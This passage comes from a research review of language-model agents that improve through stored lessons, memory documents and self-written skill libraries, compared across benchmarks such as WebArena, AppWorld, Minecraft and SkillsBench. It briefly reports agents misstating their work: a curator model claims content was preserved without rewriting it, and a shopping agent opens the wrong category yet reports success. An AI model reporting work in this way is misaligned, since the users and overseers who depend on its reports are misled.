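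Insights alone did better than trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%) but worse on ALFWorld (50% against 55%). Zhao and colleagues think this is because questions call for general guidelines, while chores depend on specific sequences of actions. The choice of trajectories also mattered, since picking them at random lowered the ALFWorld score from 59% to 42.5%.

Two of their other tests on HotpotQA suggest that the agent's gain came less from teaching itself. When GPT-3.5, the model that did the acting, also wrote the insights, success was 32%, compared with 31% from trajectories alone. Most of the benefit of the insights therefore seems to have come from having a stronger model, GPT-4, read the logs. When GPT-4 also read the agent's own reflections on its failures, success fell to 29%, almost as low as ReAct's. The researchers suspect that the reflections contained invented claims,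 which would fit the poor diagnoses in Reflexion's own examples.

### ReasoningBank: strategies labelled by the agent's own judge

Unlike ExpeL, *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) needs neither a separate training phase nor an environment that reports success. The agent starts with an empty memory and receives tasks one after another. After each web task, the model that runs the agent reads the request, the trajectory, the final state of the page and the agent's reply, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It then writes up to three memory items about why the attempt worked or how to avoid the failure.

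Every item has a title, a one-sentence description and a content field for the reasoning. For the spending task, the title might be "Check that a list is complete". The description might be a warning that an app may show only part of its results, and the content could be advice to look for further pages before counting or adding anything. The instructions are to write advice that isn't tied to a particular website or request, so the item wouldn't mention the payment app or the number 20.

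To find stored items for a new task, the software compares the embedding of the new request with those of earlier requests. It then adds the items from the most similar earlier task to the agent's instructions. At each step, the agent has to state whether it will use each item. The software adds new items to the store without merging or deleting any.

The software therefore searches by task rather than by the content of the lessons. A lesson about incomplete lists could help with a request about songs, but the software has stored it under a request about spending, so it will probably retrieve lessons from an earlier music request instead. Making a lesson's text more general doesn't help much if the lesson is still indexed by a specific request.

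Retrieving more memory items can lower an agent's success rate. On the 187 shopping tasks in WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 39.0% without memory and 49.7% with items from one earlier task. Its success rate fell to 46.0% with items from two earlier tasks and to 44.4% with items from four, or about ten fewer tasks than with items from one. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra items add conflicts or noise.

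The table gives success rates on 684 WebArena tasks. Synapse stores successful trajectories, and AWM stores workflows from successful attempts. In this comparison, both used the same retrieval and storage as ReasoningBank, so the differences in success rate should come from what each design extracts.

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
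| Synapse | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| AWM | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |
| ReasoningBank, learning from five attempts per task | 51.8% | 56.3% | 48.8% |

ReasoningBank also helped on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 reported bugs in software projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 38.8% of the bugs with it, up from 34.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 57.4%, up from 54.0%. On the web tasks, the memory increased the total number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) by only about 4%, partly because agents needed fewer steps.

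Learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%, but adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. This is probably because an agent that follows a workflow copied from a failed attempt is likely to fail again, whereas a lesson from that attempt can describe what to avoid.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found similar success rates anywhere from 70% to 90% accuracy, which is surprising because Reflexion depends so much on its evaluator. Perhaps many lessons are useful even when the judge mislabels the attempt. An agent could learn to check for further pages from an attempt that did so, whether or not the judge thought the attempt had worked. Alternatively, the agents may not have relied much on the advice. Zhao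 and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found that agents often ignore or misuse condensed lessons.

### Learning more from extra attempts

An agent can also make several attempts at one task and keep the best. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when the model is in use. Ouyang and colleagues also use the extra attempts to improve the memory. In the parallel version, the agent makes, for example, five attempts at the same task. The model compares them, looks for what the better ones have in common, and writes up to five memory items. In the sequential version, the agent rechecks one attempt several times, and the notes it makes along the way also contribute to the memory.

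ReasoningBank tested two ways of learning from extra attempts, one that compares attempts at the same task and one that works sequentially, on shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without memory, choosing the best of five attempts raised success from 39.0% to 42.2%. With ReasoningBank's memory and lessons drawn by comparing the five attempts, success rose from 49.7% to 55.1%. Drawing lessons from each attempt separately gave 52.4%, so about half of the gain depended on the comparison. The sequential version reached 54.5%.

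A randomly chosen attempt out of the five also did better than before, at 53.0%. This score doesn't benefit from picking the best attempt, which suggests that the lessons themselves had improved. With weaker memories, the paper's own figures show that extra attempts raised performance slightly, from 40.6% to 41.2% for Synapse and from 44.4% to 45.5% for AWM, although the paper claims that they reduce it.

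### Dynamic Cheatsheet: one document, rewritten after every task

Another way to avoid retrieval errors is to keep all the lessons in one document and have the agent read the whole thing. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, let a curator, the same model with different instructions, rewrite the document after each answer:

Mₜ = Cur(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ, yₜ)

Mₜ is now a single document, and yₜ is the model's answer to task xₜ. The curator must choose which solutions to include in the document without access to the correct answers. In a second version, the software first retrieves the three earlier questions most similar to the new one, along with the model's answers to them. The curator uses these to update the document before the model answers the new question.

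The memory can pass on a good method only after the model has found one. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24, GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the second version. Early on, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it in the document and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to do the arithmetic by hand and only improved from 12% to 14%.

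GPT-4o stored a program, whereas most of the lessons discussed so far are written advice. *Metis* (2026) compares the two forms and finds that text carries over to unseen tasks more reliably, while code is more efficient to run.

Some of Dynamic Cheatsheet's reported gains come from its prompt rather than its memory, because the prompt also tells the model how to approach problems and use Python. Suzgun and colleagues measured the prompt's effect with a version whose memory document always stays empty. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23.3% with the plain prompt, 36.7% with the empty document and 50.0% with the memory. The memory accounts for about half of the improvement, or four problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the empty document made almost no difference to the score (59.6% to 60.1%),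 and the second version of the memory raised it to 68.7%.

Other results were flat or negative. GPT-4o fell from 53.2% to 44.0% on engineering questions with the first version of the memory, and to 51.2% with the second. Smaller models gained less or did worse. Suzgun and colleagues explain that these models produce too few correct solutions to fill the memory with anything useful. But selecting what to keep seems to help, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 26.7% on AIME 2024 when given its entire history of questions and answers.

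A single document has clear advantages for the paging lesson, because the curator can keep both the page size and the code that worked, and the agent will see both when it gets to the music app. However, the curator has to preserve the lesson in every later rewrite. If it has a 99% chance of doing so after each task, the chance that the lesson is still there after 100 tasks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Suzgun and colleagues had already noticed models taking shortcuts, such as stating that the previous content was preserved instead of writing it out again.

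### Context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a more dramatic failure, which they call context collapse, in a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. After 60 steps, the agent's memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

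A model that has to reproduce a long text tends to summarise it, and this design lets the summary replace the original. The next rewrite starts from the summary, so the agent can only recover the lost lessons by learning them again.

It is less clear how often this happens, because the figures come from one case study. Dynamic Cheatsheet still beat the agent without memory on all four of the paper's AppWorld measures, so the risk doesn't cancel out the method's benefits. Zhang and colleagues also warn of a slower problem they call brevity bias. Repeated attempts to improve a prompt tend to produce short, generic instructions, such as a reminder to write tests that check whether the code behaves as expected.

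### ACE: adding to the document instead of rewriting it

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. It keeps the single document but divides it into separate bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, a short piece of content, such as a strategy or a common mistake, and counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. In the experiments, one model played three roles:

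1. The generator attempts the task and marks which bullets helped or misled it.
2. The reflector studies the trajectory and any feedback, and draws lessons from them, in several rounds if necessary.
3. The curator turns these lessons into a few new or changed bullets.

Ordinary software then merges the changes into the document by appending new bullets, updating existing ones in place and removing near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings. Because the model never writes out the whole document, it can't accidentally shorten it all.

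The paging lesson would become a bullet about the payment app, with its page size and perhaps a line of code, and those details would stay the same while the agent worked on other tasks. The agent would read the bullet before the music app task, but it would still have to see that a rule about one app may hold for another. If it then added a bullet about the music app, the two might look so alike that the software deleted one, along with the correct page size for that app. ACE mostly prevents accidental summaries, but it makes the document longer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra length is a modest drawback because providers can reuse a model's earlier processing of the same text. In a test with GPT-5.1, such reuse covered 91.8% of the input.

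ACE was tested on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the average of four scores, which cover single tasks and groups of related tasks on both a normal and a harder test set.

| Set-up | Average |
|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 42.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | 51.9% |
| ACE, learning during the test | 56.1% |
| ACE, learning during the test after practice on training tasks | 59.5% |
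| ACE, learning only from training tasks, without correct answers | 57.2% |
| ACE, learning only from training tasks, with correct answers | 59.4% |

The paper's main comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet uses ACE's score of 59.5%, a lead of 7.6 points. A later table shows that ACE reached this score after practicing on training tasks. Without practice, its lead is 4.2 points, which is the fairer number if Dynamic Cheatsheet started with an empty document. ACE's gain over ReAct is large with or without practice.

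The separate reflector accounts for only a small part of ACE's gain. Without it, and with only one pass over the training tasks, ACE still reached 55.1%, achieving about three quarters of its full gain. The reflector added 1.7 points, and repeated passes added another 2.6. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's fixed sequence of roles as one option among many and lets agents evolve the procedure.

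ACE did well on AppWorld without correct answers because the agent writes code, and code that fails usually produces an error message. It gets no such signal on FiNER, where the model has to label items in financial documents. The model scored 70.7% on FiNER without memory. When ACE learned during the test with access to the correct answers, accuracy rose to 76.7%, but without them it fell to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute ACE's document. This seems to conflict with ReasoningBank's tolerance of a judge that is wrong more than a quarter of the time. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank shows the agent items from only one earlier task, while an ACE agent reads every bullet, including the bad ones.

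## Libraries of skills that the agent writes for itself

An agent that has learned to ask for further pages still has to write the code for it every time. It could instead save a function that fetches a complete list and call it whenever it needs to. Such a function is called a skill, and the agent's collection of saved skills is its skill library. Since one function can call another, the agent can also build new skills from old ones, which is harder to do with written advice.

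### Voyager's cycle in Minecraft

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, tried this in Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. Their agent, Voyager, runs on GPT-4 with frozen weights. It doesn't see the screen. It reads a text description of its situation and acts by writing JavaScript programs, which call ready-made functions for basic actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. It repeats this cycle:

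1. GPT-4 proposes a task. It knows what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks the agent has completed or failed. Its instructions are to discover as many different things as possible without choosing anything too hard.
2. GPT-3.5 drafts a general plan for the task. The software compares the embedding of this plan and the latest feedback from the game with the embeddings of the stored skills' descriptions, and retrieves the five closest skills.
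3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, with the retrieved skills in its context window.
4. The software runs the program. The game reports what is missing, e.g., seven more iron ingots for a chestplate, and the interpreter reports errors in the code.
5. A second copy of GPT-4 reads the agent's new state and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, this copy writes a critique and the process returns to step 3. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it asks for a different task.
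6. If the task is complete, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the software stores the program under the embedding of that description.

In one example, the program tried to craft an acacia axe. Minecraft has no such item, so the interpreter returned an error, and GPT-4 changed the program to craft a wooden axe.

Reflexion stores notes about failures, whereas Voyager uses its critiques only while working on a task and stores only the program that finally passed. Voyager instructs GPT-4 to make each function generic because later functions will build on it. For instance, a program for making an iron pickaxe could call older programs that mine and smelt iron.

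### What the library added

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It needed six rounds on average to make its first wooden tool. AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent that splits a goal into smaller ones, needed 92 rounds, and ReAct and Reflexion never made one. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, the hardest kind to make, and it did so in just one of three runs.

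The other agents also lacked Voyager's task proposals, so these figures don't show how much the library alone helped. Running Voyager without its library is a better test. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before, with three runs per task and a limit of 50 rounds. The table shows how many runs succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of rounds.

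| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (39) | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Lava bucket | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (21) |
| Compass | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (26) | 3 of 3 (18) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without its skill library. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 and needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds, so on these tasks the library mostly saved time. AutoGPT went from no successes to four when given the same library, although Voyager had written the skills. These results come from three runs per task, so only the general pattern is informative.

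In the original world, the library made no clear difference to how quickly the agent made its first wooden and stone tools, when the library still contained few skills. The agent took 21 rounds to make iron tools with the library and 29 without it. In longer runs, the agent without a library found fewer and fewer new items.

Other parts of the system mattered at least as much. Replacing the proposed tasks with random ones reduced the number of items by 93%. Removing self-verification, in which the second copy of GPT-4 checks the result, reduced it by 73%, the largest drop for any type of feedback. Without this check, the agent can't tell whether to retry a task or move on, which is consistent with the evaluator's importance in Reflexion.

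The evaluator here is a language model, but it has good evidence because the inventory shows whether the agent has an item such as an axe. It still made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. That error wastes a working program. The opposite error would be worse for the library, because the software would store a broken program that later programs might call.

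### From programs to instruction files

A mining function keeps working because Minecraft's rules stay the same. Websites and office documents vary more, and the skill systems built for them rely more on text. One of these is Agent Workflow Memory (2024), which stores workflows. It appeared as AWM in the ReasoningBank comparison, where it helped two of the three models.

Anthropic published a common file format, Agent Skills, in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a one-line description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads skills in stages. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and description. If a skill looks useful, the agent reads the instructions, then opens the other files as it needs them. The coding agents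 Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode can all load the same folder.

Showing the agent only a one-line description of each skill saves a lot of space in the context window, but it makes the description very important, because an agent that doesn't recognise a skill from that line will never read the rest.

The format spread quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of about two million skills, although the total may include duplicates from different sources. Most contain no code. In a sample of 767,430, about 60% consisted of SKILL.md alone, and Markdown files outnumbered Python files by more than seven to one. The typical skill today is therefore closer to a manual than to one of Voyager's programs.

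### Rewriting skills after a failure

*Memento-Skills* uses folders of this kind as an agent's memory and has the agent revise them. The agent starts with five basic skills, such as web search, and alternates between a read phase and a write phase as it answers questions. In the read phase, a small retrieval model picks a skill, or the agent writes a new one if none fits. The agent then follows the skill to answer the question, and a language model with access to the correct answer judges the result.

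The write phase updates the skill's success rate, which is its successes divided by its uses. If the answer was wrong, the agent also saves a general tip, and a model identifies the skill most responsible for the error and edits its files. If that skill's success rate has fallen below a threshold over enough uses, the model writes a replacement instead. The agent then tries the question again.

A unit test guards against harmful edits. The system makes up a test case, runs the edited skill on it and has the judge score the output. If the skill fails, the system restores the previous version. This should catch edits that break a skill outright. It protects less well against misunderstandings, since the system writes both the skill and the test, much as the Reflexion agent wrote its own tests.

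The researchers tested the system with Gemini 3.1 Flash on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, with the questions split into training and test sets. GAIA questions require web browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning, while Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-written questions in eight subject areas. The baseline retrieved skills, ran them and collected feedback, but never improved the skills.

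| Test questions | Without skill improvement | With skill improvement | Skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (65) | 52.3% | 66.0% | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (342) | 17.9% | 38.7% | 235 |

On GAIA's training questions, success rose from 65.1% to 91.6% over the retries, but the judge knew the answers, so the test results are more informative. The gain on the test is harder to explain, because the researchers found that most of the skills improved in training were never used on the test questions, which were too different. The gain was about nine questions, so perhaps a few skills produced most of it, or some of it was luck. On Humanity's Last Exam, they report that the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another, so the larger gain there is easier to credit to the skills.

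A separate experiment on retrieval supports the same conclusion. The trained retrieval model ranked an appropriate skill first in 58% of cases, compared with 53% for an ordinary embedding model, but the agent's success rate rose only from 79% to 80%. The agent must therefore have succeeded in at least a fifth of the cases even though the top-ranked skill was not appropriate.

### What code gains over prose, and what it risks

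A program runs the same way each time, while written instructions leave every step to the model. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, measured the difference on financial tasks, such as choosing a portfolio, estimating its losses in a crisis and extracting figures from company filings. They gave agents written procedures, executable tools or both, all made by people, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The procedures alone raised the average score by 0.056, and the tools alone raised it by 0.195.

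Precision is one reason for the gap. To choose among 30 shares, an optimiser needs a table of 900 numbers that describes how their prices move together. If a model copies the table to pass it to a tool, the last few digits can change, which can alter the best portfolio. A script can avoid this by reading the stored numbers directly.

With both procedures and tools, the gain was 0.162, less than with tools alone. Bek and colleagues mention that the agents' access differed between these conditions, so this doesn't show that the procedures did harm. The full package added 0.278 on portfolio tasks but only 0.054 on the analysis of company accounts, where there was less to calculate. Since the tools contained working solvers that people had written and checked, the experiment shows how much good code helps an agent without showing that agents can write such code.

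Code is also easier to check than advice, which produces no error message when it's bad. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the interpreter reports it.

But a program can also run without errors and return a wrong answer. In one SkillsBench task, an agent had to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. A skill written in another agent session stated that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the agent used the script without checking the units and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task was probably ambiguous. The lack of a check is still a concern, because the skill's instructions stated the assumption openly. The human-written skill for the same task warned against assuming millimetres.

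Building skills from other skills compounds small errors. If a program calls ten others and each works 98% of the time, the whole program works only about 82% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. Checking each part doesn't solve this. Bek and colleagues chained their tasks into a nine-stage process in which an agent with human-written skills had to deliver a portfolio that met a client's rules. Each skill worked in isolation, but the agent lost the client's requirements somewhere between them. The 33 portfolios were close to optimal, but none followed the rules, even though the check at every stage reported success.

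Wrong code also does more damage when an agent reuses it. Researchers have tested this on AppWorld with deliberately wrong skills. Agents also create and reuse insecure tools.

### Skills written before the task

SkillsBench measures how well agents write skills without practicing the task. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with human-written skills and a fixed set of tests. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, closing about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

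These skills help most when the agent needs a procedure that it wouldn't choose by itself. In one task, agents had to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that implement it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

Users should probably expect a smaller gain than this average from skills in general, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, the human-written skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by prescribing a procedure too elaborate for the task. Long manuals also helped less than short ones. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points on average.

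On three combinations of model and harness, Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Human-written skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points, and self-written ones subtracted between 8.1 and 11.5. But the agents wrote their skills before they attempted the task. In one session, the agent read the task, looked around its environment and wrote the skills, under the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task with those skills. The agent writing the skills had no trajectory to learn from and no evaluator feedback on what went wrong, so this is weak evidence against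 Voyager or any other system that stores what worked.

The poor result makes sense for much the same reason that models struggle to correct themselves without feedback. The same model writes the skill and uses it, so the skill can contain only what the model already knows or notices in the environment. For example, a model that doesn't know which method hydrologists use won't learn it by writing a manual.

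That would explain a gain of zero but not a loss of eight to 12 points, so Li and colleagues examined trajectories from tasks with especially large differences. In ten of the 12 they checked for Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took up time the agent needed for the task. In one run, the authoring session produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because that session wasn't supposed to solve the task. The run ended before the solving session had produced anything.

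Some of the loss remains unexplained. A skill that the agent never opens shouldn't lower the success rate, yet the losses were largest with Codex and Gemini CLI. Missing runs can account for at most about three points of the loss with Gemini CLI and one with Codex. The trajectories came from extreme cases, so agents may have used the skills more often in other cases. The runs may instead have differed in some other way.

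The best result for a self-written skill is no more encouraging. On a task about a faulty web page, the self-written skill led to success every time, while the human-written skill never did. But the agent that wrote the successful skill had already inspected the page on which the second session would be tested. The skill listed that page's faulty components and the elements that the tests would check, so it would be of little use for another page.

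The size of the loss also varies between studies. An earlier version of SkillsBench reported an average loss of only 1.3 points. Tao and colleagues later had GPT-6 Luna write its own skills for 83 of the tasks, and its success rate fell from 45.5% to 42.9%.

Bek and colleagues found that skills agents wrote for themselves had almost no effect in finance. The average score across eight models was 0.366 with no skills, 0.528 with human-written documents and tools, and 0.371 when agents wrote their own documents. These agents, too, had to write their documents before answering, and within the same limit of 12 turns. Comparing their score with 0.528 is a little unfair, because they wrote only documents and most of the human advantage came from tools. But human-written documents alone added 0.056, more than ten times the 0.005 added by the agents' own.

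### Skills written from attempts and test results

The results are much better when agents learn from attempts. For *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a training version of each of 83 SkillsBench tasks. In each round, four agents attempt the training version using different strategies. Another agent compares the passing and failing attempts and writes or edits a skill based on the differences. A separate session then checks the skill for answers copied from the training task and for signs that an agent might ignore it. In the second round, fresh agents use the skill, and their attempts reveal missing or misleading instructions. The final test is on the original task.

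Tao and colleagues used the same data in October 2026, with a method called Skill∞ that gives the optimising agent more freedom. The agent starts with a generic skill that contains no advice about the task. It studies how other agents use the skill on the training task, writes one or two new versions, tests them and picks one to develop further, up to a total of four versions. An independent reviewer rejects any version that makes no substantive change or that agents never open.

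| Skills | SkillEvolver experiments (Claude Opus 4.6) | Skill∞ experiments (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Self-written before the task | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Anthropic's skill-creator, adapted to run without people | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| Human-written | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| SkillEvolver, two rounds | 56.9% | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ | not tested | 60.7% |

Skill∞ beat human-written skills by 4.3 points, while skills that the same model wrote in advance did worse than using no skills. SkillEvolver beat human-written skills by 13.3 points in its original experiments but did slightly worse than them with GPT-6 Luna. These results suggest that skills learned from attempts can match human-written ones, but they are weaker evidence that learned skills are reliably better.

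The optimising agent in Skill∞ had a lot of information that someone writing a skill in advance lacks. It could see full trajectories, which tests failed, the score for every new version, and whether agents had opened the skill. It could also read the tests and reference solutions for the training task, but not for the final task.

In an example from Tao and colleagues, an agent has to export the parts of a 3D scene. With the generic skill, all 60 individual parts passed, but a file that combined several of them failed the geometry check. The optimising agent compared the failed attempt with the reference program and saw that the reference assigned each part to its nearest named group and used its position in the whole scene. It added these rules and an export script to the skill. Agents with the new skill passed all five final runs, which agents with the generic skill had failed. The optimising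 agent could hardly have written the rule about position so precisely without the failed test and the reference program.

This also makes the comparison with human authors uneven. The contributors to SkillsBench had to write skills for a whole class of problems, and the benchmark's rules barred them from including solutions to a specific task. Skill∞ tuned each skill to one task, with access to that task's training tests. The results by subject reflect this difference. Skill∞ did far better than human-written skills in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%, on only five tasks) and software engineering (65.7% against 47.1%). The human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, and in finance Skill∞ scored slightly lower than agents with no skills (26.7% against 28.9%). A few attempts may not be enough to discover the specialist knowledge that some tasks require.

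Both studies have a control that helps separate the effect of feedback from that of simply having the chance to write a skill. In the SkillEvolver experiments, Anthropic's skill-creator had the same training task, and other agents reviewed its drafts, which people would normally do. It cost more per task than SkillEvolver ($6.97 against $3.92), but scored only four points higher than using no skills, compared with a gain of 27 points for SkillEvolver. Extra effort alone therefore doesn't explain SkillEvolver's gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to watching fresh agents use the skill. A second round of this raised success from 48.2% to 56.9%.

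The procedure that Skill∞ follows is itself a skill, and the agent improved it before using it on the 83 tasks. A task skill's score S is its average result on a set of tasks. The score of the procedure m is the average improvement it produces:

S(m; Q) = the average, over practice problems q in Q, of S(final skill for q) − S(initial skill for q)

The original procedure often selected new versions that only tied with the old one. The agent detected this and added a rule that a tied version must show progress on the failure it was meant to fix. It then selected 54% of tied versions, down from 83%. With the original procedure, success on the 83 tasks was 55.9%, about the same as with human-written skills, so the improved procedure accounts for the 4.8 points that put Skill∞ ahead.

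These methods need tests, and Tao and colleagues note that theirs works only where software can score attempts reliably. The final tasks also closely resembled the training tasks, differing in such things as the data format or the range of values. In both studies, a separate skill was prepared for each task, so, unlike Voyager, the agents did not have to find the right one in a large library.

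## Whether stored lessons improve results on unseen tasks

SkillEvolver and Skill∞ tuned each skill to one task and then tested it on a close variant of that task. An agent in ordinary use may get a request quite different from anything in its memory. This raises the questions of whether an agent does better on held-out tasks with stored lessons than without them, and whether the content of the lessons causes any improvement.

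An agent with stored lessons may do better on unseen tasks even if the content of the lessons doesn't help. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 held-out tasks without memory and 55 with it. The lessons may have helped, but the instructions that introduce them may also have made the agent plan more carefully, and might have done so whatever text followed. To find out, researchers have to change the lessons and keep everything else the same.

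### Learning from failures alone

Most of the agents described so far could learn from their successes, or at least received some signal about which attempts had failed. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao and colleagues took away both. Their agents start with an empty memory and learn only from failed attempts:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) if attempt t failed

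Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ if attempt t succeeded

A verifier decides which line applies, but the update rule U no longer receives the verifier's judgement rₜ. The agents also aren't told that only failures reach their memory, so an agent can treat the record of a failed attempt as a success.

The researchers tested three systems on ALFWorld, WebShop and corrected versions of τ²-bench and WebArena. ReasoningBank stores short strategies. SkillOpt edits a single skill document after each batch of tasks and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate validation set. Evo-Harness sorts its lessons into general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task. The researchers used ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not run every model with every system.

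For each model, the researchers picked training tasks that it had failed three times in a row without memory, up to 200 on ALFWorld and fewer elsewhere. They froze the memory at several points and tested it on held-out tasks. After each memory update, they also let the agent retry the tasks that had led to that update. The recovery rate is the share of these retries that succeeded.

Agents recovered from some of their failures, but their scores on held-out tasks mostly stayed flat or fell. On the four WebArena sites, ReasoningBank's recovery rates ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, and most models finished at or below their starting score on held-out tasks. The table gives some individual results. WebShop scores include partial credit.

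| Environment | System and model | Held-out score at the start | Held-out score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, forum | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| WebArena, forum | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| WebArena, shop administration | ReasoningBank, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop | Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| WebShop | SkillOpt, GLM-5.1 | 27.4% | 27.7% |
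| WebShop | SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6% | 32.2% |

The last row shows that learning from failures can transfer. Some of the losses also amount to only a few tasks, because the forum has just 27 held-out tasks and the agent attempts each once. The fall from 55.6% to 48.1% is two tasks, and the fall from 25.9% to 7.4% is five. The general pattern is more convincing than any single row because it recurs across systems, models and environments.

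The recovery rate probably overstates how much the agents learned, since a retry can succeed by luck. A model that solves a task one time in five has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row (0.8⁴). Tasks that an agent has failed repeatedly will therefore include some that it would eventually have solved without any lesson.

More experience didn't close the gap when Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld experiment to 800 tasks with three models. The held-out score fell further for Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness and levelled off for Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt, although both agents continued to recover some of the tasks they had failed.

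These conditions are much harsher than those most agents face. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks can learn from its successes, and it often gets an error message or a failed test when something goes wrong. The results are therefore good evidence that agents learn little from failure alone, but they don't show that memory in general fails to transfer.

### Four kinds of faulty lesson

To find out why the lessons helped so little, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators compare stored lessons with the trajectories they came from. They sorted the faults into four kinds. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across 11 combinations of model, system and environment.

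| Fault | What happens | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|---|
| False success | The agent records something that contributed to the failure as good practice | 19.7–43.8% |
| Misattribution | The agent overlooks the real cause or invents another | 24.6–53.2% |
| Distortion | A correct observation loses its conditions or becomes too certain | 19.5–35.1% |
| Harmful guidance | A mistaken judgement becomes an instruction that can cause new failures | 23.0–43.2% |

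One ALFWorld task shows a false success. The agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching all ten drawers and then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there and searched the other shelves for the lamp until it reached the 30-step limit. In its memory, the agent described this as a successful search and advised finishing one type of container before starting on another, even though doing so had used 20 of its 30 steps.

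In the example of misattribution, an agent in the WebArena shop had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves". It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" instead, decided that this was close enough and reported success. Its lesson was to confirm the current category from the labels on the page, but it had already done that, and the labels had correctly shown a different category. It needed a rule to check that the category name matched the requested one exactly.

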